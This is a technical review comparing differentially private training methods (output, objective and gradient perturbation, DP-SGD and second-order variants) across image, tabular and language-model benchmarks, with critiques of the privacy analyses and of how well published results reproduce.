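DP-UTIL used three datasets: 100,000 loans from the company LendingClub, to be graded from A to G; 40,000 patients, to be classified as positive or negative for COVID-19; and the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10. Half of each dataset was used to build an attack, which left training sets of 25,000, 5,000 and 15,000 records. The neural network had two hidden layers of 64 units. Without privacy, it reached 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.8% on COVID-19, compared with 37.5% and 66.1% for logistic regression. Because the network barely beat a linear model, these results provide little evidence about private deep learning.

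Jarin and Eshete varied ε from 0.01 to 10,000 and reported utility loss, the share of the non-private accuracy that a private model loses. For example, a 20% utility loss from a non-private accuracy of 66.1% leaves 52.9%.

### Accuracy of logistic regression

The table gives the utility loss in per cent at ε = 1. A dash marks a value without a published figure.

| Dataset | Input | Objective | Gradient | Output | Prediction |
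|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | about 0 | 14.5 | 12.9 | 20.1 | about 0 |
| LendingClub | 54 | 36.8 | 36 | – | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 23–25 | – | at least 49 | about 0 |

Objective and gradient perturbation performed almost equally on the first two datasets. Output perturbation was the worst method on COVID-19 at every ε below 10 and on CIFAR-10 at every ε below 1,000. On the loan data, it lost 66.5% at small budgets.

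The choice of λ explains much of this. Jarin and Eshete fixed λ at 10⁻⁴ for logistic regression. With 5,000 patients, the sensitivity is 4, and the classical formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 17 per weight at ε = 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues found in 2011 that output perturbation did best on Adult at λ = 10⁻², a value that would cut this noise a hundredfold. The results therefore show how output perturbation performs with a regulariser suited to non-private training.

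The near-zero losses of prediction perturbation come from a guarantee that covers each prediction separately. The method adds noise of scale 1/ε to the votes for each prediction, and Jarin and Eshete describe no accounting across predictions. Under basic composition, labelling the 25,000 loans in the test set at ε = 1 each would use a total budget of 25,000. The other four methods use their budget once, and anyone can then query the model any number of times without using more.

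The objective perturbation results on CIFAR-10 also look wrong. The loss was 23% to 25% for every ε up to 10. At ε = 0.01, the pure-privacy noise vector has an average length of about 41 after division by n, and its component along a typical image is about 0.74. The images of one class can add at most 0.05 to the average gradient when training starts, so the classifier should have been guessing, with a loss of about 73%. At ε = 10,000, where the noise is negligible, the loss was still about 18%, so something other than noise separated this implementation from the non-private baseline.

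### Output perturbation and DP-SGD in federated learning

Pustozerova, Baumbach and Mayer (2023), in *Analysing Utility Loss in Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, extended the comparison to federated learning, in which several parties train models on their own records and a server averages the weights. They trained logistic regression on 10,000 records each from LendingClub and Purchase-100, which sorts shoppers into 100 groups by 600 yes/no attributes. Without privacy, a model trained on all the records reached 86% on LendingClub and 56% on Purchase-100. They split the records equally among 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes.

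The table gives the utility loss in per cent, with ranges over the numbers of nodes.

| ε | Purchase-100, DP-SGD | Purchase-100, output | Loans, DP-SGD | Loans, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100 | nearly 100 | 40–50 | about 80, below ε = 1 |
| 10 | 60–90 | 90–100 | 15–35 | 60–80 |
| 100 | 20–50 | 70–90 | – | – |

DP-SGD was more accurate at every budget that offers meaningful privacy. Output perturbation overtook it on both datasets, but only at ε of about 1,000 or more. Pustozerova and colleagues calculated the noise there with the classical Gaussian formula, far outside the range where it is valid. At a stated ε of 100, the formula gives about half the noise required, and the true ε is about 300. At a stated ε of 1,000, the true ε is about 22,000.

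They bounded the sensitivity of each node's weights by 2/(nλ), where n is the number of records at the node and λ is again 10⁻⁴. With 32 nodes, each holds about 312 records, so the bound is 64, compared with 2 for a single model trained on all the records. Averaging 32 independently perturbed models reduces the noise by a factor of √32, but it is still 5.7 times as large as in the single model. Pustozerova and colleagues chose λ by a search on the pooled data, where weak regularisation adds less noise than at a small node.

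The bound also assumes that records have length at most one. Without rescaling, a Purchase-100 record can have a length of up to 24, and Pustozerova and colleagues do not describe rescaling the records. If they did not rescale them, output perturbation received too little noise, which favoured it, but it still lost at ε = 10 and ε = 100.

Repeated communication hurt output perturbation more than DP-SGD. With two nodes and ε = 100, output perturbation lost 10% of its accuracy on the loans and 20% on Purchase-100 after one round of averaging, and more than 40% on both after five rounds. Pustozerova and colleagues added up the ε of the rounds, so each of five rounds gets a fifth of the budget and needs five times the noise. With tighter composition, each round would need only a little over twice the noise.

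### Membership inference

Jarin and Eshete also tested their models with membership-inference attacks, which guess whether a given record was in the training data. They trained ten "shadow" models with the target's architecture on other data, then trained a random forest to tell from a model's predicted probabilities whether a record was in that model's training data. Their leakage score is the attack's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

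Even without privacy, the attack scored only 0.12 against logistic regression on CIFAR-10. With noise, it scored about 0.012 against objective perturbation at all budgets and 0 against output perturbation up to ε = 100. Against gradient perturbation, it scored about 0 below ε = 1 and rose to 0.043 at ε = 10,000. It reached about 0.05 against input and prediction perturbation. For the CIFAR-10 network, the attack scored 0.010 at ε = 1 and 0.079 at ε = 10,000 against gradient perturbation, and it reached 0.38 against input perturbation.

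Jarin and Eshete recommend objective perturbation for two-class logistic regression, but their evidence is thin because COVID-19 was their only two-class dataset. On it, objective perturbation was slightly less accurate than gradient perturbation at ε = 1, and both had leakage scores close to zero up to ε = 100. A low score may also just mean that the noise made the model useless, as with output perturbation on CIFAR-10.

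High scores are more informative, because a valid guarantee at ε = 0.1 limits this score to about 0.05 for any attack. Input perturbation on the loan data scored 0.1 ± 0.05 for ε between 0.01 and 1, so those models probably had too little noise for the smaller budgets.

The third measure counts the training records that the attack correctly identifies, without accounting for false alarms. On the loan data, the attack identified 14,113 of the 25,000 records used to train the output-perturbed model at ε = 100. But the leakage score was only about 0.007, so the attack also flagged over half of the people who were not in the training data.

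### Why the network has no output or objective perturbation

For the neural network, Jarin and Eshete tested input, gradient and prediction perturbation. They left out loss and output perturbation, which are mathematically difficult to apply to deep networks, because they had found no reproducible implementation. At ε = 1 on the COVID-19 data, gradient perturbation had an accuracy loss of 7.0% with the network and 12.9% with logistic regression. On the loan data, for ε up to 1, gradient perturbation lost about 40 percentage points more, and input perturbation about 75 more, than prediction perturbation.

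Wu and colleagues' sensitivity bound for output perturbation relied on convexity to keep shared gradient steps from widening the gap between two runs. Without convexity, each step can widen the gap by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ. With ηβ = 0.1, a hundred steps can multiply it by nearly 14,000, and the two runs may end in different local minima.

If the final weights must lie in a ball of radius 10, two models can be at most 20 apart, which gives a crude bound. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian formula then requires noise with a standard deviation of 20 × 4.84/0.5, or about 194, on each weight. In a network with 100,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 61,000, while the weight vector has a length of at most 10. More data would not reduce the noise, because the bound of 20 does not shrink with n.

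Objective perturbation fails for another reason. Its proof requires every possible output to be the unique minimiser for exactly one noise vector, on either dataset. With a single weight w, the objective (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1. Adding a random noise term b·w moves the lowest point to the left of −1 if b is positive and to the right of 1 if b is negative, so it never falls between them.

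Suppose replacing one record shifts this curve to the right by 0.01. Outputs between −1 and −0.99 then become possible. The original dataset could never produce them, so an observer who sees one knows which dataset was used. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 on b, such outputs occur about 0.3% of the time, roughly 300 times as often as a δ of 10⁻⁵ allows. A further problem is that if the optimiser stops in the wrong local minimum, its output depends on the path it took.

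### Polynomial and convex substitutes

One way around the problem is to replace the loss with a low-degree polynomial in the weights. The data then affect training only through the polynomial's coefficients, so adding noise to the coefficients protects everything computed from them, whether or not the loss is convex. However, the approximation can be poor. Near zero, the logistic loss of a score z is about ln 2 − z/2 + z²/8. At z = 5, the true loss is 0.007 but the polynomial gives 1.32, so training penalises the model for a confident correct prediction. The polynomial can also be very large, since a quadratic in 100,000 weights has about five billion coefficients.

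Squared loss is already quadratic, so its results reflect the effect of the noise without the approximation error. *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy* (Romijnders and Koskela, 2024) tests this case under the name sufficient statistics perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.33, with replace-one neighbours, the method reached 19% to 21% accuracy on three sets of non-linear features, while noisy gradient methods reached 41% to 42.5%.

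Their main proposal makes the network itself convex. A ReLU unit, the standard building block of such networks, outputs u·x when that is positive and zero otherwise, and learning where to switch makes the loss non-convex. The convex version fixes the switches in advance:

1. Draw P random vectors u₁, …, u_P.
2. For each record x, note which products uᵢ·x are positive.
3. Predict with the sum of x·vᵢ over those i, and train only the vectors vᵢ.

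The convex model's prediction is linear in its trained weights, so adding a regulariser makes the loss strongly convex. The model has P times as many weights as an ordinary linear model. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.33, DP-SGD reached 42.5% accuracy on the ReLU network and 41.5% on the convex model. Noisy gradient descent with fixed batches, releasing only the final weights, reached 41.0%. On MNIST, the convex model was more accurate than the network.

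The privacy proof for fixed batches requires a small learning rate. Romijnders and Koskela assumed this condition held in their main experiments and enforced it only in an additional one. Since the convex loss is a regularised GLM, output and objective perturbation should also apply to it, but they did not test either method.

*GCON* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies objective perturbation to graph convolutional networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as people in a social network, by mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. GCON protects the links between nodes and treats features and labels as public. It removes the non-linear steps between rounds of mixing, which leaves a single linear layer to train with a convex loss, and perturbs that loss.

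The privacy analysis has to cover every node that one link affects. If each node keeps a share α of its own features in each of m rounds, adding or removing a link changes the mixed features of all nodes by a total of at most

2(1 − α)/α · [1 − (1 − α)^m].

For two rounds this is 0.48 at α = 0.8 and 2.88 at α = 0.2. DP-SGD does badly here because one link changes many gradients. With two layers and up to ten neighbours per node, its sensitivity is at least 20 times the clipping bound.

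GCON scored higher than every other private method, including DP-SGD, on four graphs at every ε from 0.5 to 4. Its lead was smallest on a graph whose linked nodes seldom share a label. Wei, Zhu and colleagues think simplifying the network loses little accuracy compared with the noise it saves. They state that the guarantee does not depend on the optimiser, but their proof sets the gradient to zero at the released weights, so it covers only the exact minimiser. The stated ε covers one training run but not their search over α, the number of rounds and the loss function.

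### Objective perturbation without convexity

*Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization* (Neel, Roth and colleagues, 2019) keeps the non-convex loss and restricts the weights to a grid. With probability one, a single grid point minimises the perturbed loss. The proof shows that if some noise vector makes w the minimiser on one dataset, adding a fixed shift towards w makes it the minimiser on any neighbouring dataset too, so the proof no longer needs to recover the noise from the output. The noise is Gaussian, which masks the shift. The argument requires every candidate to have the same length, so the algorithm first maps the grid onto a sphere with one extra dimension.

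The method needs an exact solver, so Neel and colleagues used an integer-programming package to minimise the number of classification errors directly, on a balanced subset of Adult with 15,682 people. They had trouble running it with more than 30 features, so they kept 23, chosen to suit the baseline, logistic regression trained with DP-SGD. Their method was substantially more accurate than the baseline in plots averaged over 15 runs. The solver always finished but occasionally took a long time.

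At this data size and ε = 1, the accuracy guarantee allows more than 100 percentage points of extra error, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiment. Neel and colleagues also give a version for continuous weights, which averages the solutions of many perturbed problems and adds Laplace noise to the average. Its accuracy guarantee requires convexity, though its privacy proof does not. The error bound grows as d^(5/4)/√(εn), which is 0.4 for these data before constants.

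The experiment also used a linear classifier, and the method does not scale to a neural network. The noise grows with the square of the largest allowed length of the weight vector, which on the experiment's grid is proportional to the number of weights. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 700 classification errors for 23 features, and it would be about three million for 100,000 weights. The dataset contains 15,682 people.

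## Linear models on fixed features against whole networks

Output and objective perturbation have no usable privacy proof for an ordinary neural network, so training every layer on private data means using DP-SGD. The alternative is to freeze a feature extractor built without private data and train only a linear layer on its outputs. The linear layer has a convex loss, so all three methods apply. Because the extractor also processes each record separately, it uses no privacy budget.

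In 2020, linear models on hand-designed features were more accurate than private deep networks. Deep networks have since overtaken them at larger privacy budgets, but features learned from public data have raised accuracy far more than any change to private training.

### Hand-designed features

In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) used features from ScatterNet, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters that turns each CIFAR-10 image into 15,552 numbers without learning from data. They trained either a linear classifier or a small convolutional neural network (CNN) on these features. They used DP-SGD throughout and cited Yu and colleagues' 2019 finding that it beats output and objective perturbation on convex problems.

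The table gives test accuracy in per cent at δ = 10⁻⁵, alongside that of the best private CNNs trained directly on pixels. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Dataset | ε | CNN on pixels | Linear on ScatterNet | CNN on ScatterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 69.3 |

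The best published private CNN on CIFAR-10 had reached 66.2% accuracy at ε = 7.53, and the linear model matched it at ε = 2.6. None of these budgets includes the privacy loss from the hyperparameter search, but leaving it out matters less for the linear model because it was easier to tune. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, the linear model's worst hyperparameter setting scored 59.5%, slightly above the best setting for the CNN on pixels.

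Without privacy, CNNs trained on pixels are more accurate than the ScatterNet models on all three datasets, so with enough data they should also be more accurate under privacy. Tramèr and Boneh tested how much data this takes by adding up to 500,000 similar images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 while keeping ε at 3. The CNN needed roughly ten times the original amount of private data to outperform the ScatterNet models. A model trained on CIFAR-10 had labelled the extra images, so the true privacy loss may be slightly higher than stated.

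### More weights or better features

Tramèr and Boneh's results don't fit the idea that smaller models are easier to train privately because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight. On MNIST, their linear ScatterNet model has more weights than the CNN on pixels (40,000 against 26,000). On CIFAR-10, shrinking the CNN from 551,000 weights to 168,000, close to the linear model's 155,000, hardly changed its accuracy.

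They traced the ScatterNet models' advantage to training speed. The best learning rate with privacy noise was about a tenth of the best rate without it, because small steps let the noise average out. At the small rate, models trained almost equally well with and without noise. The ScatterNet models made faster progress at that rate.

A rough calculation shows why extra steps don't make up for weak features. Suppose a run takes T full-batch steps with learning rate η, and the gradient in some useful direction stays at size g. The signal moves the weights by ηTg. At a fixed budget, the noise in each step grows with √T, and summing T independent draws adds another factor of √T, so the noise also moves the weights in proportion to ηT. The ratio of signal to noise therefore depends on neither T nor η. Better features improve it by making g larger, and more records improve it by shrinking the noise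 in the average gradient. The calculation ignores curvature, which eventually limits both movements.

### CIFAR-10 without public data

In the earliest DP-SGD result on CIFAR-10, Abadi and colleagues reached 67% accuracy at ε = 2 in 2016 after pretraining on CIFAR-100, a related image set that they treated as public.

For training from scratch, the largest advance came from De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*. They reached 81.4% at ε = 8, compared with an earlier best of 71.7% at ε = 7.5. Several researchers had argued that DP-SGD would fail on very large networks, but the winning model was a 40-layer Wide-ResNet. De and colleagues combined five changes:

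- Large batches reduce the noise in the averaged gradient.
- Group normalisation replaces batch normalisation, which mixes records and so makes it impossible to bound the effect of one image.
- Weight standardisation rescales the convolutional filters, which speeds up training.
- Augmentation multiplicity averages the gradients of several altered copies of an image before clipping, so the image still contributes at most C.
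- Parameter averaging releases a running average of the weights, at no extra privacy cost.

According to *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026), these changes together raised validation accuracy from 50.8% to 79.7%. De and colleagues did not count their extensive tuning in ε, and they beat earlier results only from ε = 3 upwards. Their networks reached 65.9% at ε = 2 and 56.8% at ε = 1, so hand-designed features kept their advantage at small budgets.

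Klause and colleagues soon added their own normalisation method to De and colleagues' recipe and reached 82.5% accuracy at ε = 8. Mokhtari and colleagues identify a 2023 method by Tang and colleagues as the leading method that uses no public data. It starts from weights pretrained on images that a random process generates, rather than from random weights.

Recent work on optimisers has mostly improved weaker baselines. *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering* (2025) trained a small CNN to about 54% accuracy at ε = 1, eight points above the next-best method. At ε = 8 it reached nearly 65%, 16 points below De and colleagues' result. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) introduces an adaptive optimiser that was slightly more accurate than DP-SGD at every tested ε above 1 but less accurate at the strictest budget.

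Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent*, adapted a second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss, to whole networks. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate the curvature matrix F from 500 public images, drawn from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.
2. Multiply each private gradient by F^(−1/2), then clip it.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the sum, as in DP-SGD.
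4. Multiply the noisy result by F^(−1/2) again and update the weights.

The update is larger in flat directions and smaller in steep ones. Because F^(−1/2) would magnify noise without limit where the loss is nearly flat, the method sets a floor on the estimated curvature. At ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, it reached DP-SGD's peak accuracy in 42.8% as many steps. Planning a run of that length from the start would lower the noise per step by about a third. Because it uses the 500 images, the method does not strictly count as one without public data, although Li and colleagues also gave the images to the competing methods that use public data.

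*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent accuracies, 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4, without pretraining. Its privacy definition protects only the images and treats the labels as public, so the same ε gives a weaker guarantee than it does for DP-SGD. The previous best under that definition was 78.37% at ε = 4.

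The privacy analysis is also open to doubt. The method randomises the network's output probabilities, computes the loss from them and then backpropagates through the network. The weight update also depends on the private image through the activations in every layer, which the noise on the output doesn't hide. With a batch of one image, for example, the update to the last layer's weights points along that image's feature vector. Unless some further step hides this dependence, the stated ε does not hold for the trained weights.

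### CIFAR-10 after public pretraining

Public pretraining changes accuracy far more than any of these methods does. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent at δ = 10⁻⁵, of De and colleagues' networks with that of the linear models in *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (Mehta, Krichene and colleagues, 2022). JFT is a very large image collection that Google has not released.

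| ε | From scratch, De and colleagues | ImageNet pretraining, De and colleagues | Linear layer on ImageNet features, Mehta and colleagues | Linear layer on JFT features, Mehta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 98.8 |
| 2 | 65.9 | 95.4 | 91.0 | 98.9 |
| 4 | 73.5 | 96.1 | 91.1 | 98.9 |
| 8 | 81.4 | 96.7 | 91.1 | 98.9 |

Pretraining on ImageNet added 38 points at ε = 1 and 15 points at ε = 8. The two ImageNet columns use different network designs, so the gap between them doesn't measure the accuracy lost by freezing the features. On ImageNet itself, De and colleagues reached only 32.4% at ε = 8 from scratch, but 86.7% after pretraining on JFT. Mehta and colleagues reached 88.0% at the same budget by training a single linear layer on JFT features. Without privacy, the linear layer alone gives 88.9% and retraining every layer of that network gives about 90.5%, so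 freezing features this good loses only about 1.6 points.

### Several methods on the same frozen features

Mehta and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison of private optimisers on frozen features. They trained every model on the full dataset at each step and tested four methods:

- DP-Adam is DP-SGD with the Adam update rule.
- DP-Newton adds noise to both the gradient and the curvature matrix of the logistic loss at every step.
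- DP-LS replaces logistic regression with least squares. It adds noise once to the sums of the features and of their products, then solves for the weights directly.
- DP-FC runs DP-SGD on the logistic loss but multiplies each noisy gradient by the inverse of a noisy feature covariance matrix, which it computes only once.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with features from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Each entry uses the best number of passes for that method and budget.

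| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Adam | 72.7 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 84.6 |
| DP-Newton | 77.8 | 78.9 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
| DP-LS | 78.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| DP-FC | 78.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Curvature helped most at ε = 0.1, where all three second-order methods beat DP-Adam by at least five points. DP-Newton then fell behind because it needs a separate curvature matrix for each class at every step, and its noise grows with the square root of the number of classes, which is a factor of ten for 100 classes. DP-FC shares one matrix across all classes and steps, and releasing that matrix raises the noise by only about 5% for ten steps.

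DP-LS is a form of sufficient statistics perturbation, which did badly in Romijnders and Koskela's experiments with features that were not pretrained. DP-LS's strong results here suggest that its accuracy depends more on the quality of the features than on the choice of optimiser.

These tables don't include output or objective perturbation, and few experiments compare either with DP-SGD and second-order methods on the same frozen features. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend two standard linear tasks on pretrained features for this comparison, but they trained all their own private models with Adam. The missing comparison matters because objective perturbation uses curvature without releasing a curvature matrix.

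The outcome would probably depend mainly on the number of classes. As in the MNIST comparisons, objective perturbation would need one binary classifier per class, which for CIFAR-100 means about ten times the noise of a single classifier. Objective perturbation would be much more competitive on a two-class task.

Preprocessing also affects such comparisons. In *The importance of feature preprocessing for differentially private linear optimization* (2023), normalising frozen CIFAR-100 features raised the accuracy of a linear DP-SGD classifier from 70.6% to 71.6% at ε = 1. Any test of the three methods would need to use the same features and scaling for each.

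### Medical images

CIFAR-10 photographs resemble the images in public pretraining sets, but medical scans usually don't. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore ran tests on EyePACS (35,126 retinal training photographs) and CheXpert (224,316 chest X-rays). The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | EyePACS, ε = 1 | EyePACS, ε = 8 | CheXpert, ε = 1 | CheXpert, ε = 8 |
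|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear on ScatterNet | 59.77 | 62.50 | 77.43 | 78.30 |
| Whole Wide-ResNet, from scratch | 55.45 | 57.65 | 76.90 | 78.68 |
| Linear on ImageNet features | 67.73 | 69.10 | 74.95 | 75.52 |
| Whole Wide-ResNet, ImageNet pretraining | 69.34 | 80.78 | 78.46 | 82.62 |

On EyePACS, training the whole pretrained network gained less than two points over training only its last layer at ε = 1, and nearly 12 points at ε = 8. A larger budget makes it worthwhile to adapt features that don't suit the task. On CheXpert, frozen ImageNet features were worse than ScatterNet at both budgets. Features from a much larger model, pretrained on two billion web images, were better at ε = 8, where a linear layer trained on them reached an AUC of 80.42.

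De and colleagues' training changes carried over unevenly. Normalisation helped in nearly every case, but augmentation generally lowered the scores on EyePACS, and parameter averaging helped only occasionally. Mokhtari and colleagues fixed the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data, so their networks trained from scratch could probably do better.

### Private language models

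Language models have instead been trained as whole networks. In *VaultGemma* (2025), a Google team trained every layer of a one-billion-parameter model with DP-SGD from the start. At its release, it was the largest open-weight language model trained this way. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The training set contained 13 trillion tokens, and each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With a noise multiplier of 0.61, the norm of the noise in the averaged gradient is about 4% of the clipping norm, even though the model has a billion weights. Training with such large batches took 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, which few organisations could afford.

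The unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document can span several sequences, and the training mixture can repeat a document up to seven times. For text that appears in seven sequences, the general bound for groups of records gives an ε of 14 and a larger δ. The δ for a single sequence is roughly one over the number of sequences in the training data, but the usual advice is to keep it much smaller.

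The table compares accuracy, in per cent, with that of two models trained without privacy. ARC-E contains easy school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA contains factual questions.

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.78 | 39.09 | 11.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.34 | 61.04 | 39.75 |
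| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.10 | 47.91 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 by 20 to 29 points and is about level with GPT-2, a model from 2019. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2. The gap is largest on TriviaQA, which depends on recalling specific facts, and differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any single passage.

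VaultGemma also performed worse than Gemma 3 at free-form text generation. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports FactScore, the share of claims in a generated text that a reference source supports. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 3 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%.

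VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation. Its developers prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model did at a measurable rate.

### Whether public data should count as free

Formally, pretraining on public data uses no privacy budget, because neighbouring datasets differ only in a private record. Mehta and colleagues conclude that special pretraining is unnecessary, since features from off-the-shelf models work well. Tramèr and Boneh also recommended public features in 2020, after reaching 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 with a linear model on features learned from unlabelled ImageNet images.

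Two years later, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, questioned whether training on data scraped from the web should count as privacy-preserving at all. A company that calls such a model "private" could cause harm and weaken public trust in differential privacy. The VaultGemma team points out that language models may also memorise personal details during pretraining. Private fine-tuning doesn't remove them, and anyone who can download the weights can try to extract them.

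These objections concern the people whose data went into pretraining, to whom the stated ε doesn't apply. They don't show that the guarantee for the fine-tuning records is false. The word "public" can also be misleading, since the JFT collection used for the best results in Mehta and colleagues' tables is not available to outsiders.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also doubt that the usual benchmarks measure how well pretraining works on sensitive data. Mokhtari and colleagues' results support this doubt. A large model pretrained on web images classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without any training on it, which corresponds to ε = 0. The same model scored an AUC of 50.73 on EyePACS, about the same as guessing. High private accuracy on CIFAR-10 after such pretraining is therefore weak evidence about private learning.

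A third objection is that pretraining helps the largest models most, and users can't run those on their own devices, so they may have to send private data to a company that can.

Mokhtari and colleagues propose separate records for four cases: no public data, ImageNet pretraining, pretraining on a named set of two billion web images, and unrestricted pretraining. For the unrestricted case they also track the best result at ε = 0, so that a private method has to beat a model trained without the private data.

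## Reproducing published accuracies (2025)

Accuracy records like those Mokhtari and colleagues propose are useful only if other researchers can reproduce the results and trust the stated ε. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) reran 11 private training methods whose inventors each claimed the best results to date. They matched the published results of all 11, but by their count only seven kept their advantage on other data, networks or privacy budgets.

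Every method in the study was a variant of private deep learning for images, and nearly all were changes to DP-SGD. The study therefore doesn't compare output perturbation, objective perturbation and DP-SGD on linear models. Its measurements of random variation still matter for that comparison, because many published accuracy gaps between the three methods are about one percentage point or less.

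### Which methods held up

Bao and Bindschaedler used ten image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to satellite images and skin lesions. When they trained from scratch, they mostly used a 16-layer Wide-ResNet at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with batches of 4,096 and 200 passes over the data, and averaged three runs. The table gives some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. A dash marks a budget with no published figure.

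| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD baseline | 32.19 | 52.75 | 71.68 |
| Reordered layers | 32.57 | 52.96 | 74.07 |
| De and colleagues' training changes | 32.42 | 56.06 | 77.79 |
| Mixing altered copies of each image | 32.57 | 57.24 | 78.49 |
| Extra normalisation (Klause and colleagues) | – | – | 72.71 |

De and colleagues' changes added 6.1 points at ε = 8 but only 0.2 at ε = 0.1, where the standard deviation between runs was about one point. The inventors of the reordered layers had reported a gain of 5 to 10 points. In the rerun, the reordered layers gained that much over two other layer orders, but only 2.4 points over the baseline's order.

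Tramèr and Boneh's hand-designed features were about four percentage points more accurate than De and colleagues' networks at ε = 1 and ε = 2. The two were level at ε = 4, and the networks were 6.3 points more accurate at ε = 8.

The other four methods gave less consistent results:

- Klause and colleagues' normalisation added one point by itself but took away 1.1 points when combined with the reordered layers.
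- Mixed ghost clipping was 2.3 points less accurate than ordinary clipping on a pretrained vision transformer. It is meant to be a faster way of computing the same clipped gradients, so the gap probably came from other differences in code or settings.
- Automatic clipping was within 0.1 points of ordinary clipping on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although it does remove a hyperparameter.
- Fine-tuning only the first and last layers was no better than fine-tuning the last layer alone on six datasets.

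The count of seven is generous. It includes a method that fine-tunes about 1% of a network's convolutional weights along with its normalisation and output layers. On Caltech 256, a set of object photographs, it reached 42.56% accuracy, compared with 80.74% for training only the last layer. The seven also include the mixing of altered copies, which Bao had co-invented.

### Why accuracies moved

Differences in code account for some of the variation in accuracy. JAX and PyTorch versions of De and colleagues' method typically differ by one to two points. The inventors of three methods had not released code, and four papers reported only one run.

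Undisclosed settings can matter more. Bao and Bindschaedler's baseline network averaged 71.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 in one experiment and 66.56% in another, presumably because the training settings differed.

Hyperparameter tuning is another cause. None of the 11 papers included its hyperparameter search in ε, and only two used a separate validation set. While testing ordinary clipping, Bao and Bindschaedler accidentally set a new record of 97.34% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. They credit the choice of pretrained network and some tuning rather than a better private method.

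The same network was trained 500 times at each budget to measure the effect of the random seed. At ε = 8, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.93 points, compared with 0.68 without privacy, and the best and worst private runs were 4.5 points apart. The accuracy of a fine-tuned pretrained vision transformer varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points at ε = 8.

Choosing among seeds can create an apparent improvement. Bao and Bindschaedler simulated a researcher who runs one method ten times, keeps the three best runs and compares them with three random runs of the same method. At ε = 8, the gap exceeded the sum of the two standard deviations in 357 of 1,000 simulations. A t-test found a significant difference in 153, compared with about 50 expected without selection. For networks trained from scratch, keeping the best three of ten runs would raise accuracy by about one point.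 This selection would also break the privacy guarantee, because anyone who can repeat it learns something about the noise.

### What a gap of one point means

Suppose two methods differ by one point on average over ten runs each, and both have a standard deviation of 0.93 points.

1. The standard error of the difference is 0.93 × √(2/10), or 0.42 points.
2. Dividing the gap by this error gives t = 2.4.
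3. With 18 degrees of freedom, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 2.10, so the gap passes, with a p-value of about 0.03.
4. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of runs.

| Runs per method | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | −1.1 to 3.1 | 0.26 |
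| 10 | 0.42 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.002 |

With a single run each, two identical methods would differ by a point or more about 45% of the time. With ten runs per method, an experiment would detect a true one-point advantage only about 60% of the time. By a rule of thumb that Bao and Bindschaedler cite, an 80% chance would take about 14 runs per method. Private training makes these repeated runs slow. In their tests, one pass over CIFAR-10 took 91 seconds with DP-SGD and 11 without privacy.

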